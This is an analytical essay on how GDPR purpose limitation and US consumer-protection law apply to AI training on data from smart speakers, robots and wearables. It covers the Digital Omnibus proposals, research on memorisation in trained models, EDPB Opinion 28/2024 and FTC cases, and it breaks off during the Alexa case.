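In March 2025, Amazon withdrew the option to keep Echo recordings out of the cloud. The option had existed only in the United States and on three Echo models. With it switched on, a speaker turned speech into text itself and sent Amazon the text. Amazon's stated reason for the withdrawal was the processing power that its AI features need. That reason concerns running a model rather than training one, and sending a recording away to get an answer is part of the service.

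The change still matters for training. Under the old setting, customers could be sure that Amazon was not training on the sound of their voices, because Amazon never had the recordings. Customers who choose to have their recordings deleted after each request now rely on Amazon to do it, and they can't check that it does.

Guo (2022) obtained 15 screenshots for *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review. Workers had shared them in closed groups on Facebook, Discord and elsewhere. Test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 robot vacuum had taken the pictures in 2020, including one of a woman on a toilet and one of a boy lying on a hallway floor. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, a company that hires people around the world to label training data. The workers who posted them were in Venezuela, where they were drawing boxes around furniture and other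 objects so that the vacuum could learn to recognise them.

iRobot replied that these were development robots with hardware and software never present in the products it sold. The people who had them were employees or paid testers who had signed agreements, and each robot carried a green sticker announcing that it was recording video. iRobot also ended its relationship with Scale AI. If all that is right, the purpose limitation analysis is short. Training was the purpose, iRobot had named it, and posting the pictures online was a breach of security by people who were supposed to be labelling them. In a follow-up article, however, several testers told Guo that they had felt misled, and that they had not understood that people would look at the images. Their agreement covered "training" without conveying what training involves. Somebody usually has to look at a picture before a machine can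 learn from it, and a notice that leaves this out has specified the purpose rather poorly.

Home robots that do chores make it hard to separate the service from the training. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot priced at $20,000. Neo could do some chores alone. For others, the owner could book a 1X employee to steer the robot remotely while looking through its cameras, and the robot would learn from the session. The owner had to approve each session, and could blur people and close off rooms. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the product could not improve without data from its customers.

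The same ten minutes of video are therefore used both to empty the dishwasher and to train the robot to empty dishwashers. Emptying this customer's dishwasher is plainly part of the service. Training the robot to empty it on its own next time is arguably part of the service too, since that is what an early buyer is paying for. Using that training in every other Neo improves the same product. If 1X used the video to train a factory robot, the link to the original service would be much weaker. The video itself does not mark where one use ends and the next begins, so the company has to separate them through its records and internal controls.

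Data from the body can reveal things that a company was not looking for. In *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, Abbaspourazad and colleagues at Apple (2024) trained models on pulse and heart signals from the watches of about 141,000 people over roughly three years. They used no labels for age or illness in this training, but the models still encoded information about the participants' demographics and health conditions. The participants had consented to join a research study. A company that sold a sleep headband and later used its customers' overnight brain recordings to train a general model of brain activity would face the same effect without such consent. A buyer who wanted to know how long they slept would be helping to build a system that might recognise depression or epilepsy. The GDPR generally prohibits processing health data unless an exception such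 as explicit consent applies, so the company could not rely on its legitimate interests alone.

### Why developers want data from real homes

The best evidence for the developers' case comes from speech recognition. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of the words wrong for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A smart speaker that gets a third of someone's words wrong is close to useless to them, and the obvious remedy is training data with more voices like theirs. The same reasoning applies to a robot vacuum trained only on tidy laboratory floors, or a sleep tracker tuned on healthy young men.

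Safety is also an argument for training robots on data from real homes. A humanoid strong enough to lift a laundry basket can hurt someone, so its developers want its training data to include events such as a toddler crawling out from behind a sofa before the robot encounters one in a customer's house. Unexpected events like this rarely happen in staged homes.

These arguments show that developers need varied data, but not that they must collect it from every customer by default. Koenecke and colleagues used interviews with people who had agreed to be recorded, and iRobot got its images largely from employees and recruits. The diminishing returns that Biega and Finck describe also weaken the case for collecting data from everyone, since data from the ten-thousandth ordinary kitchen improves a model much less than data from the first kitchen of an unusual kind. A company could pay for recordings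 of the accents its system handles badly.

Volunteers differ from other people, and data collected only from them will leave out those who trust the company least, so the product may keep working badly for those people. A company also can't always tell in advance which homes are unusual. I expect collecting from everyone by default would find more rare cases than recruiting volunteers, though it would also gather many recordings that add nothing.

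The first objection is that buyers lack choice. They usually can't get a smart speaker without accepting the clause about improving models, and few will find an opt-out where one exists.

Bystanders have even less say than owners over whether their data is used to train a model, though that data is just as useful for training. Examples include a guest's accent in a voice recording and a robot's footage of a cleaner walking past.

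Training is also hard to undo. Amazon, for example, may keep using systems trained on a recording after the customer has deleted it. How far the law applies to a finished model is a separate question, but the difficulty of undoing training is a reason to settle the purpose before it starts.

### The legitimate-interests test

A company that wants to train an AI model without asking each customer for consent will usually rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB applied the three-step test for legitimate interests to AI models in an opinion of December 2024.

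A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly described and real at the time, not speculative. Commercial interests can qualify. "Developing AI" is too vague for a regulator to assess, but "reducing the smart speaker's errors with Scottish accents" is specific enough.

**Necessity.** The company must need these data and have no less intrusive way to get a similar result. To improve recognition of Scottish accents, it would have to explain why recordings from paid volunteers would not be enough, or why it needs recordings from every household in Europe when the errors are concentrated in one country. It might also keep only the requests that the device failed to recognise correctly.

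In the balancing test, the company weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people recorded, taking into account what they could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, whether children are involved and what safeguards it has adopted. This test is hard to pass with household data. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's processing and how little its users could expect it, particularly when the user was a child. The point about children also applies to a speaker in a family kitchen, which routinely records them.

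Companies have had more success with public data. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training on posts that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted Meta's interest as legitimate, found no less intrusive method that would work as well, and considered that users could opt out. Little of that reasoning applies to speech recorded at home, because unlike someone posting publicly, a person talking near a smart speaker has normally chosen to address only the others in the room.

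People whose data a company processes on this basis have a right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR. The right is absolute for direct marketing. To object to training, a person must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the objection. Objections are most effective before the training run, so a company that takes the right seriously would announce its plans well ahead and give people time to object. The right does little for the dinner guest, who doesn't know about the recording and whom the company probably couldn't identify in its files.

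### Why a legal basis does not settle compatibility

Passing the balancing test gives the company a legal basis, but the company must still comply with purpose limitation. The balancing and compatibility tests draw on some of the same facts, such as people's expectations and the safeguards, which is probably why discussions of AI training often merge them. But the balancing test compares the company's interest with the customer's, while the compatibility test compares the new use with the old one.

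The balancing test for legitimate interests and the compatibility test can give different results. For example, a speaker maker might tell customers that it will use recordings only to carry out their requests, then some years later want to train a speech recogniser that helps emergency call operators understand callers with strong accents. The company's interest is strong, and if it removes names, alters the voices and lets people object, the balance might well come out in its favour. But the new use would probably fail the compatibility test, because it is a different product for different people and the company had expressly ruled it out. The company would then have to ask for consent.

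A strong interest would help the maker even less if it had collected the recordings with consent, or if the EDPB's position on connected cars also applied to speakers.

A device maker that lists AI training in its privacy notice from the start doesn't have to assess whether training is compatible with the original purpose. Every maker therefore has a reason to list it, even with no plans to train a model. The main check is then the requirement that purposes be specific, along with necessity and data minimisation.

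### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

The European Commission proposed to settle the question of legal basis in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to show necessity, pass a balancing test and provide safeguards, including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

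Supporters of the clause mainly wanted certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counted it among the package's gains because it would confirm that consent is not the only basis for large-scale training. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, described the present reliance on consent as barely workable. A legal commentary, *Digital Omnibus*, expected less from the clause because companies can already invoke a legitimate interest in AI and would still have to assess each case. The commentary also pointed out that it is often hard to predict what an AI system will derive from data, a problem the clause does not solve.

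Member states in the Council were unconvinced at first. In March 2026, Latvia argued that the proposed articles raised concerns about the GDPR's technological neutrality, the idea that the same rules apply whatever the technology (comments circulated by the Council of the EU as *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). A compromise text of 15 April, drafted under the Cypriot presidency, rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe (2026) noted that this was a harder line than the EU's data protection authorities had taken in February, when they favoured the clause provided it came with safeguards.

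The substance of the deleted article survived only in recital 33a. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, can influence how courts read it but don't bind anyone. In June, Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that without the article it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI. At the end of that month, a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, and the Council took the package off its agenda, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

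Ireland took over the presidency in July. In September the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) called restoring the legal basis the priority, because member states could interpret a recital differently. The same month, a leaked Irish draft restored the clause as Article 88bis. According to *KI* (2026), a statement by the privacy organisation noyb, Germany had wanted to go further and cut back people's rights to information and to the correction of false data held by AI companies.

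The Council adopted its position, including Article 88bis, on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's objections concerned the lack of an impact assessment and the protection of trade secrets, among other issues, but not AI training itself.

### What noyb fears and what the Council intends

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the core of Article 88bis as allowing companies to process personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system or model. White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, speaking for the Council, as saying that the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while keeping established policy goals.

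In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the result "a digital expropriation of Europeans". On noyb's reading, companies would no longer have to argue that their interest prevails, because the law would presume it. This would apply even to data people entered decades ago and to people who have never been customers of an AI company. noyb adds that most European firms lack the data and capital to benefit, so Google, Meta and Microsoft would gain the most.

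On Cornelißen's account, the claim that the law would assume the outcome overstates what the clause does. The legitimate-interests basis includes balancing, so a clause that refers companies to that basis also refers them to the balancing. noyb partly concedes this in its September statement, which predicts that the balance would almost always favour AI. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement on the leaked draft by ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, expresses the worry more carefully. It warns of a presumption that AI processing has great value to society, which would tilt the balance before anyone has looked at the facts. That seems a fair description of the risk, because when legislators single out one interest by name, a company's lawyers will quote it, and a regulator will need more confidence to find against the company.

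noyb is on firmer ground about safeguards. The Commission had offered an unconditional right to object. The Council refers to Article 21, under which a company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds. noyb dismisses the reference as empty because Article 21 applies anyway. Cornelißen reads it as covering AI processing on any legal basis, and in that case it would add something, since the right does not currently extend to processing based on a contract. A speaker owner could then object to AI processing that Amazon justified by its contract with them.

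The word "operate" may matter more to households than "develop". A television maker that uses AI to sort viewers into segments is operating an AI system, and Schrems warns that companies could use old data for any project with an AI component. The television maker would still have to pass the balancing test, and people could still object to direct marketing without giving a reason. But the clause would give the company a new argument for sorting viewers, which has little to do with training AI.

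### What would change for data from the home

Article 88bis deals with the legal basis for AI training. As Cornelißen and noyb describe it, it does not declare training compatible with the purpose for which a company collected the data. A doorbell maker that wanted to train a general model on five years of stored clips would have its legitimate interest recognised but would still have to compare the old purpose with the new one. ETUCE expects the clause to allow use "far beyond the educational purposes" for which schools collected data, but that follows only if courts read the clause as implying compatibility too. A company could argue for that reading because a rule on AI development would achieve little if most existing data could not be used. The opposing argument is that the legislators knew how to write such an exemption, since the Commission's proposal on research reuse expressly sets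 aside the conditions of Article 6(4).

The Council also kept the separate rule on reading information from a device, which the Commission had wanted to move into the GDPR. Consent remains the norm. The existing exception for a service the user has requested would expressly include the service's functions, and the further exceptions in Cornelißen's summary include:

- a provider's own anonymous audience measurement
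- the security of the service or the device
- measuring advertising that relates only to the content on display.

None of the exceptions mentions training a model. A maker might claim that learning is one of the "functions" of its speaker, but that claim is weak if the speaker works just as well without the customer's recordings. So Article 88bis would probably help a company that trains on social media posts more than one that collects sound and pictures from equipment in people's homes.

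The Council's treatment of sensitive data would have a similar effect. It would allow health data and other protected categories in training material only when they are there incidentally. A company that finds them would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would not help with sleep tracker data, because a sleep tracker is meant to collect health data. An earlier draft, from May, was stricter about assistants. It excluded sensitive data that users had supplied in prompts, and required companies to protect data they couldn't erase "against any further processing", as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported.

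The proposed Article 25a, a less noticed provision on pseudonymisation, could loosen purpose limitation more directly. Data with the names replaced would not count as personal data for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. Cornelißen advises anyone who buys pseudonymised training data to watch this provision. If a thermostat maker sold coded heating records to an AI developer that had no means of tracing the homes, the developer could use them for any purpose, because purpose limitation applies only to personal data. The thermostat maker would still be responsible for the sale. The GDPR would still apply to contractors that only label images on a company's instructions, and it would be hard to claim that people can't be identified from pictures of their faces or recordings of their voices.

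None of this is law. The European Parliament had no position on 25 October, when Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported on the Council's text, and Rudl expected one in February 2027. In June, two of Parliament's committees produced a joint draft report that largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Once Parliament has a position, it will negotiate with the Council and Commission, and any line of the text can change. The revised device rule would take longer still, because member states would have 24 months to write it into national law.

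## Whether the limit still applies once the data are in a model

Deleting a recording does not change a model that a company has already trained on it. The model is a large file of numbers called parameters. The company can copy the file, sell it, build it into another product or train it further for a different task, and the customer has no say in any of this.

Purpose limitation applies only to personal data, so whether it still applies after training depends on whether the model's parameters count as personal data about the people in the recordings. If they do, any new use of the model reuses the household's data and must be compatible with the original purpose. Otherwise, the rule stops applying when training ends.

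### How a model can retain its training examples

Training is meant to capture patterns, and a model can learn what coughing sounds like without storing any particular person's cough. In practice, models also store some of their training examples almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Recovering such an example from the model's answers is called extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats extraction as evidence that the model contains the example, because a long and unique passage is very unlikely to have come from anywhere else.

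Extraction of training data is easy to overstate. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a chatbot told to repeat a passage will do so whether or not it trained on it. Researchers therefore need to check whether a method works better on training examples than on similar examples the model has never seen.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data, though these are averages from particular models and methods. According to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), memorisation increases with repetition, model size and the amount of surrounding text an attacker can supply. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) adds that rare or unique sequences are also at risk. Household recordings contain both repeated and rare sequences.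 For example, a parent may ask the speaker to play the same bedtime story every night and mention an unusual illness only once.

A weaker kind of attack, membership inference, tries to establish only whether a particular example was in the training data. But if a company trained a model only on videos of people who had fallen at home, even learning that someone's video was in the training data would reveal that they had fallen.

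### What researchers have recovered from speech, image and video models

Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) ran the speech experiment closest to a smart speaker's situation, in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*. They trained a speech model on audio alone, without transcripts, and then taught it to transcribe using other recordings from which they had removed names that follow a title such as "Mister". They then took about 1,000 sentences from the original audio and replaced the name in each with noise, as in "Mister NOISE has Lyme disease". The model filled in the correct name for roughly 1.5% of the sentences. It never did so for sentences outside its training data, so it must have memorized the names from the audio. In earlier work by Amid and colleagues, on a system trained with transcripts from the start, the figure was 11.8% with silence in place of the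 name. An attacker would need to know the rest of the sentence, so acquaintances pose more of a danger than strangers.

Membership inference on speech is much less successful. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested two models whose training data are public. Each attack's score is the chance that it ranks a training example above an outside one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a popular collection of read speech, the attack scored 0.94 against one of the models. But a simple classifier that did not use the model scored 0.998, because the training and test recordings sounded different. On collections without such differences, the attacks scored about 0.5.

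On one collection of speeches, the attacks scored 0.62 and 0.68, but only about 0.5 when the researchers replaced the speaker's voice with a synthetic one. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models memorise the link between a voice and its words. That would be worrying for a household, since smart speakers record identifiable people saying particular things. But the classifier that never consulted the model scored 0.67 on the same collection. The synthetic voice also removed the original recording conditions, so the drop may have had little to do with memorisation.

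In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who has a recording can tell if a company trained a model on it. They fine-tuned three audio models on some of 1,285 recordings from recent YouTube videos, so they knew which recordings had been used. Existing methods did little better than guessing, and their own method scored 0.60. Their method also needed the probabilities the model gives to each word, which the owner of a smart speaker would not normally see. A family that suspects a company of training on its recordings therefore currently has almost no chance of proving it from the model.

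Image models have reproduced pictures from their training data. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, describe a 2023 attack by Carlini and colleagues on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Carlini's team took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, generated 500 pictures for each, and confirmed 94 copies among the 175 million results. Sharma and Martiniani recovered training images without captions. They repeatedly added noise to a picture and had the model remove it, until the result stopped changing. Many of the stable pictures were training images, including stock photographs and shop templates that appear on many websites. A photograph of a family's living room that appeared only once in the training data would be much less likely to be recovered this way.

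How much can be learned about the training data varies greatly with the type of model. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) extracted 698 training images from one model, 36 from another and five from a third. The extraction started from part of each image, which an outsider would rarely have. For video, *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified training clips with scores of 0.83 and 0.97 on two open generators, while *VMDT* (2025) found that the generators it tested did not reproduce training videos verbatim. These two results are compatible, because a model can respond differently to a clip it was trained on without being able to reproduce it.

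These experiments show that speech and image models can retain personal details. None of them involved a company's model trained on data from its customers' homes, so they do not establish how much a particular robot vacuum's or smart speaker's model retains.

### Hamburg's answer

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, makes the best-known argument that language models contain no personal data. A language model breaks text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word. It stores numbers representing, among many other things, how likely the fragment "ller" is to follow "Mü", rather than the name "Mia Müller" itself. The authority contrasts this with coded information that the Court of Justice has found to be personal data, such as internet addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Those codes point to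 a person or a person's property, whereas the fragment "ller" points to nobody.

The authority considers extraction attacks weak evidence of storage, because a model may produce a true statement about a person by chance, and checking whether it did requires the training data, which are rarely public. Under the court's case law, information is personal only if somebody could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority doubts that extraction attacks meet either condition.

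It follows that storing a language model is not processing personal data, and that people can't demand that a company correct or erase what is in the model, although they keep those rights over what users type in and what the system answers. It also follows that a developer's unlawful training of a model does not make it unlawful for another company to use it. The Danish authority has taken a similar view, comparing a model to a statistical report.

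The token argument is less persuasive than it looks. Any digital file consists of small units that mean nothing alone, and a photograph of a face is still personal data when a computer stores it as numbers. The test is whether somebody can get the information back, so the authority's case depends mostly on its claim about the effort required. That claim depends on the state of the technology, which changes. The paper also covers only language models, so its reasoning may not apply to a model that recognises voices or faces.

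Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the finding controversial, and other German regulators have sounded less certain. The Baden-Württemberg authority noted that a person may be identifiable from numerically coded data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that AI models can reproduce personal information verbatim, and opened a public consultation. The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) takes a middle position, in which the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output.

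### Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must decide case by case. It accepts that training data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

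A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or that its answers to queries would reveal such data, whether or not the user was looking for them. The assessment must take into account all the means somebody could reasonably be expected to use. The company has to supply the evidence, for example by documenting how it limited the personal data it collected and how well the model resists attacks. Some models can never pass, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

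The board also says regulators may consider membership inference, but the Hamburg authority holds that membership attacks reveal nothing about what a model stores. A result like that of *VidLeaks* could therefore count against a company under the board's analysis but would be irrelevant under Hamburg's.

The opinion then considers three scenarios in which a company trained a model unlawfully. They differ in whether personal data remain in the model and in who uses the model.

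| Who uses the model | Personal data still in the model? | What follows from the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained it | Yes | The regulator decides case by case whether the later use is also unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training counts against it. |
| Another company | Yes | The regulator looks at whether the new user made an appropriate check of the model's origins, including any finding by a court or regulator. |
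| Either company, after anonymisation | No | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect it. New personal data that users supply remain protected. |

In all three scenarios, regulators can still act against the original training, and in serious cases may order the company to delete the model. The second scenario constrains trade in models. For example, a vacuum maker that buys an obstacle detector would need to ask where the training pictures came from, whereas under Hamburg's view it would not.

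The opinion leaves two gaps on purpose limitation. It uses "unlawful" to mean training without a legal basis, so it does not cover a company that had a legal basis but broke its promise about what it would use the data for. It also does not analyse compatibility, saying only that the compatibility test may be relevant and that regulators should assess whether it applies.

The third scenario is odd for customers because the more thoroughly a company removes their data from the model, the freer it is to use the model for purposes they would have refused. That makes sense if the only danger is that somebody learns about the customers, but a model can also be used against people who were never in the data.

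### A purpose for the model itself

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose a rule to close this gap. A company could train, use or pass on a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. A parallel rule would cover anonymised datasets, and anyone training a model on one would have to show why the data were originally collected.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main example is a hospital research group that trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from the voices of patients who volunteered to improve psychiatric care. The group anonymises both the data and the model, then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls to its hotline. They also cite the UK Biobank, a store of volunteers' health data for research, which shared anonymised datasets with insurers.

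The argument rests on these premises:

1. Purpose limitation in the GDPR covers personal data and nothing else.
2. With the right techniques, a company can train an anonymous model on personal data.
3. The purpose for which people gave their data therefore does not bind whoever holds the model.
4. The model can predict private facts about anybody whose voice or image is available, including people who were not in the training data.
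5. Those people have rights when somebody applies the model to them, but they often can't use them. An insurance applicant who refuses the analysis may simply get no policy.
6. People who supply data reasonably expect that nobody will use the results to harm others.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that the law should control the model from the moment of training, even before anyone uses it on a particular person. Their argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is sound. The sixth premise concerns what people expect, and they offer no survey evidence for it, though the American survey by Apthorpe and colleagues suggests that people care a great deal about who receives information and on what conditions.

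Anybody training a model would have to check the origin of the data and assess in advance what else the model could be used for, intended or not. If any of those uses were high-risk, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register. A developer who wanted to publish such a model openly would need the authority's permission. The authority could instead require "hosted access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets approved users send queries.

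Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote before the final text of the EU's AI Act was available, and criticised the draft for regulating uses of AI while leaving the sale or transfer of models largely unregulated. In a 2025 talk with the same title, after the Act had become law, they still described the reuse of models as outside both the Act and the GDPR.

### Objections to purposes for models

The law firm Cripps, responding to a consultation on generative AI, argued that purpose limitation can't work in the conventional way for general-purpose models, because they respond to unpredictable requests. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's definition has a further problem, because a general-purpose model may draw on thousands of datasets, each collected for its own purpose. No single use would fit them all, so a strict reading of the rule would ban the model.

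Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would answer that models which can do almost anything most need supervision, and that registration and hosted access work even when nobody can list every use. In places they also ask only for compatible purposes, which is less strict than their definition. The looser test would allow some general models, but it doesn't show that a stated purpose would do much to restrain them. A list of forbidden uses, such as scoring job applicants, would probably restrain them more. The proposal suits household products better, because the purpose of a product like a snore detector is easy to state.

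Compliance with a purpose limit on models could be hard to check. An insurer could build a licensed model into a larger scoring system that never displays a diagnosis. An outsider would see only the price of the policy, and the audio experiments suggest that testing a model reveals little about its training data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves call the existing purpose rule "rather toothless", partly because regulators rarely enforce it, so it is unclear why a second rule would do better.

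They reply that the new rule would not rely on individuals noticing a breach. A supervisor could use the register to see which models exist and what they are for, and anyone using a model would have to prove its origin. Hosted access would also let the developer see who is using the model. These measures would work reasonably well for companies that expect an inspection, but they would do little about a copied model file or a company that trains a second model to imitate the first.

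Limiting the reuse of models can mean losing benefits, because models are expensive to train and many second uses are good ones. Reuse can also protect privacy. If a hospital can't adapt an existing fall detector, it may have to film more patients falling. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that people will volunteer less data if they can't trust that it will be used only for the stated purpose, so limits on reuse support research in the long run. This is plausible for medical studies that depend on volunteers, but weaker for household devices, whose buyers mostly supply data because the product is built to collect it.

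### A fall detector in an insurer's hands

Suppose a company in the EU sells a camera that watches for falls in the homes of older people. The company tells customers in its privacy notice that it will use the video to detect falls and to train its fall-detection model, and they agree. The model learns to measure how steadily people walk and how long they take to get out of a chair. Two years later, the company licenses the model to an insurer. Applicants for a policy film themselves walking across a room, and the model gives each of them a frailty score that affects the price. The insurer never receives any video from the camera company's customers.

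The training is acceptable if the company had a legal basis for it, including for any health data, because the customers knew about it and the purpose was specific.

If the company was already planning the insurance product when it trained the model, it was processing its customers' video for a purpose it hadn't disclosed. That purpose would very likely fail the compatibility test, because customers bought the camera for help after a fall and would not expect their video to help an insurer charge frail people more. The same applies if the company later uses the stored video to train the model to predict frailty, which it might well need to do because detecting falls is a different task. But if it first thought of insurers after training and licensed the model unchanged, it did nothing new with the video.

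The licence itself breaches purpose limitation only if personal data remain in the model. If Hamburg's reasoning extends beyond language models, none do. Under Opinion 28/2024, the company would have to show that nobody could realistically extract the customers' data. If it can't, it has passed on their data for an incompatible purpose. A model that outputs only a score probably leaks less than one that generates pictures, although the insurer might receive the whole file and could examine it more closely. Whether the customers have a complaint therefore depends on a technical property of the model that they can't check.

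The insurer processes personal data when it scores applicants, so it needs a legal basis, and also explicit consent or another exception if the score counts as health data. Consent is of doubtful validity if applicants who refuse cannot get a policy. If the score largely decides the outcome, the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions may also apply. The AI Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance among its high-risk uses. It requires testing and human oversight for these uses but does not prohibit them. The insurer complies with purpose limitation, because it collected the applicants' videos to assess their applications and used them for that.

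So everyone can follow the present rules on purposes. Contextual integrity does not help the customers much either, since no information about them has moved. Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, the company would break the rule by licensing the model and the insurer by using it.

If a hospital licensed the same model to find patients who need a physiotherapist, that would also be a new purpose. A strict reading of the proposal would forbid it, but few of the camera's customers would mind. The insurer's use is objectionable because it disadvantages people much like those who supplied the video. A rule for models would work better if it borrowed the GDPR's compatibility test, which considers consequences, than if it required the purposes to match.

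A ban on frailty scoring in insurance would protect the applicants more directly, and would also cover an insurer that trained its own model on data from paid volunteers. But it would not help customers whose video a company had used to make some other product that they would have refused to help build. Their only remedy is a purpose limit that still applies to the model.

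## How regulators and courts enforce the rule

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the doorbell maker Ring to destroy models it had built from customers' videos. The order applied whether or not anyone could extract customers' data from the models, a question on which European regulators disagree. Yet the United States has no general federal rule on purpose limitation. The European Union has one, but its authorities have rarely applied it to household products.

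### Incompatible uses and broken promises

European data protection authorities enforce purpose limitation itself. They have to show that a company used personal data in a way incompatible with the stated purpose, but not that it misled anyone. A breach of Article 5 of the GDPR can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the authority can also order the company to stop. The rule applies even to very small cases in which nobody loses money. In 2019 the Belgian authority fined a mayor €2,000 for sending election messages to email addresses he had received in correspondence about a planning matter.

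The European case closest to household smart speakers began the same year, after a Belgian broadcaster revealed that Google's contractors were listening to Assistant recordings. Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings to prohibit the reviews for three months, and Google told the authority that it had already paused them across the EU. The intervention quickly stopped a secondary use, but it produced no judgment binding on other companies.

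The FTC relies mainly on a 1914 statute that prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Most states have a similar law.

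Under these laws, a company's promises limit how it can use data, much as the stated purpose does in Europe. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' details, rented them out anyway, and then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to details it already held. The FTC treated the retroactive change as unfair, which comes close to a ban on incompatible secondary use. But Gateway would have broken no promise if it had announced from the start that it would rent out its customer list.

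Privacy lawyer Andrew Folks told IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, that American deceptive-practices laws offer clearer routes to enforcement and broader remedies than general privacy statutes. Texas used its deceptive-practices law in cases that Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024 and Google settled for $1.375 billion in 2025.

### Vizio, Alexa and Ring

The first important household case came in February 2017, when the FTC and New Jersey's attorney general sued Vizio over automatic content recognition (ACR), software that identifies what is on a television's screen. InternetUA's *Смарт-телевізори стежать за тим, що ви дивитеся* (2026) reports that Vizio turned ACR on by default, recorded viewing second by second on 11 million sets, and added the software to older sets through remote updates. According to the complaint, Vizio also helped buyers of the data attach age,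 income, marital status and other facts to each household. The menu called the feature "Smart Interactivity" and mentioned programme offers and suggestions.

Vizio paid $2.2 million, or 20 cents per television. It had to delete viewing data collected before March 2016 and obtain express consent, through a prominent notice, for any future collection.

Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting head, supported the settlement but questioned the claim that sharing viewing data was unfair, because the law requires substantial injury. Her doubt explains why so many American cases rely on deception. A viewer who sees an advertisement based on what they watched has usually lost no money, and an agency that can't show an injury has to show that the company made a misleading statement.

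The Alexa case of May 2023 had firmer legal ground because the United States does have a purpose-based rule for children's data. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the FTC's rule implementing it, a company may keep a child's data only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely by default and failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked it to delete the recordings. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children.

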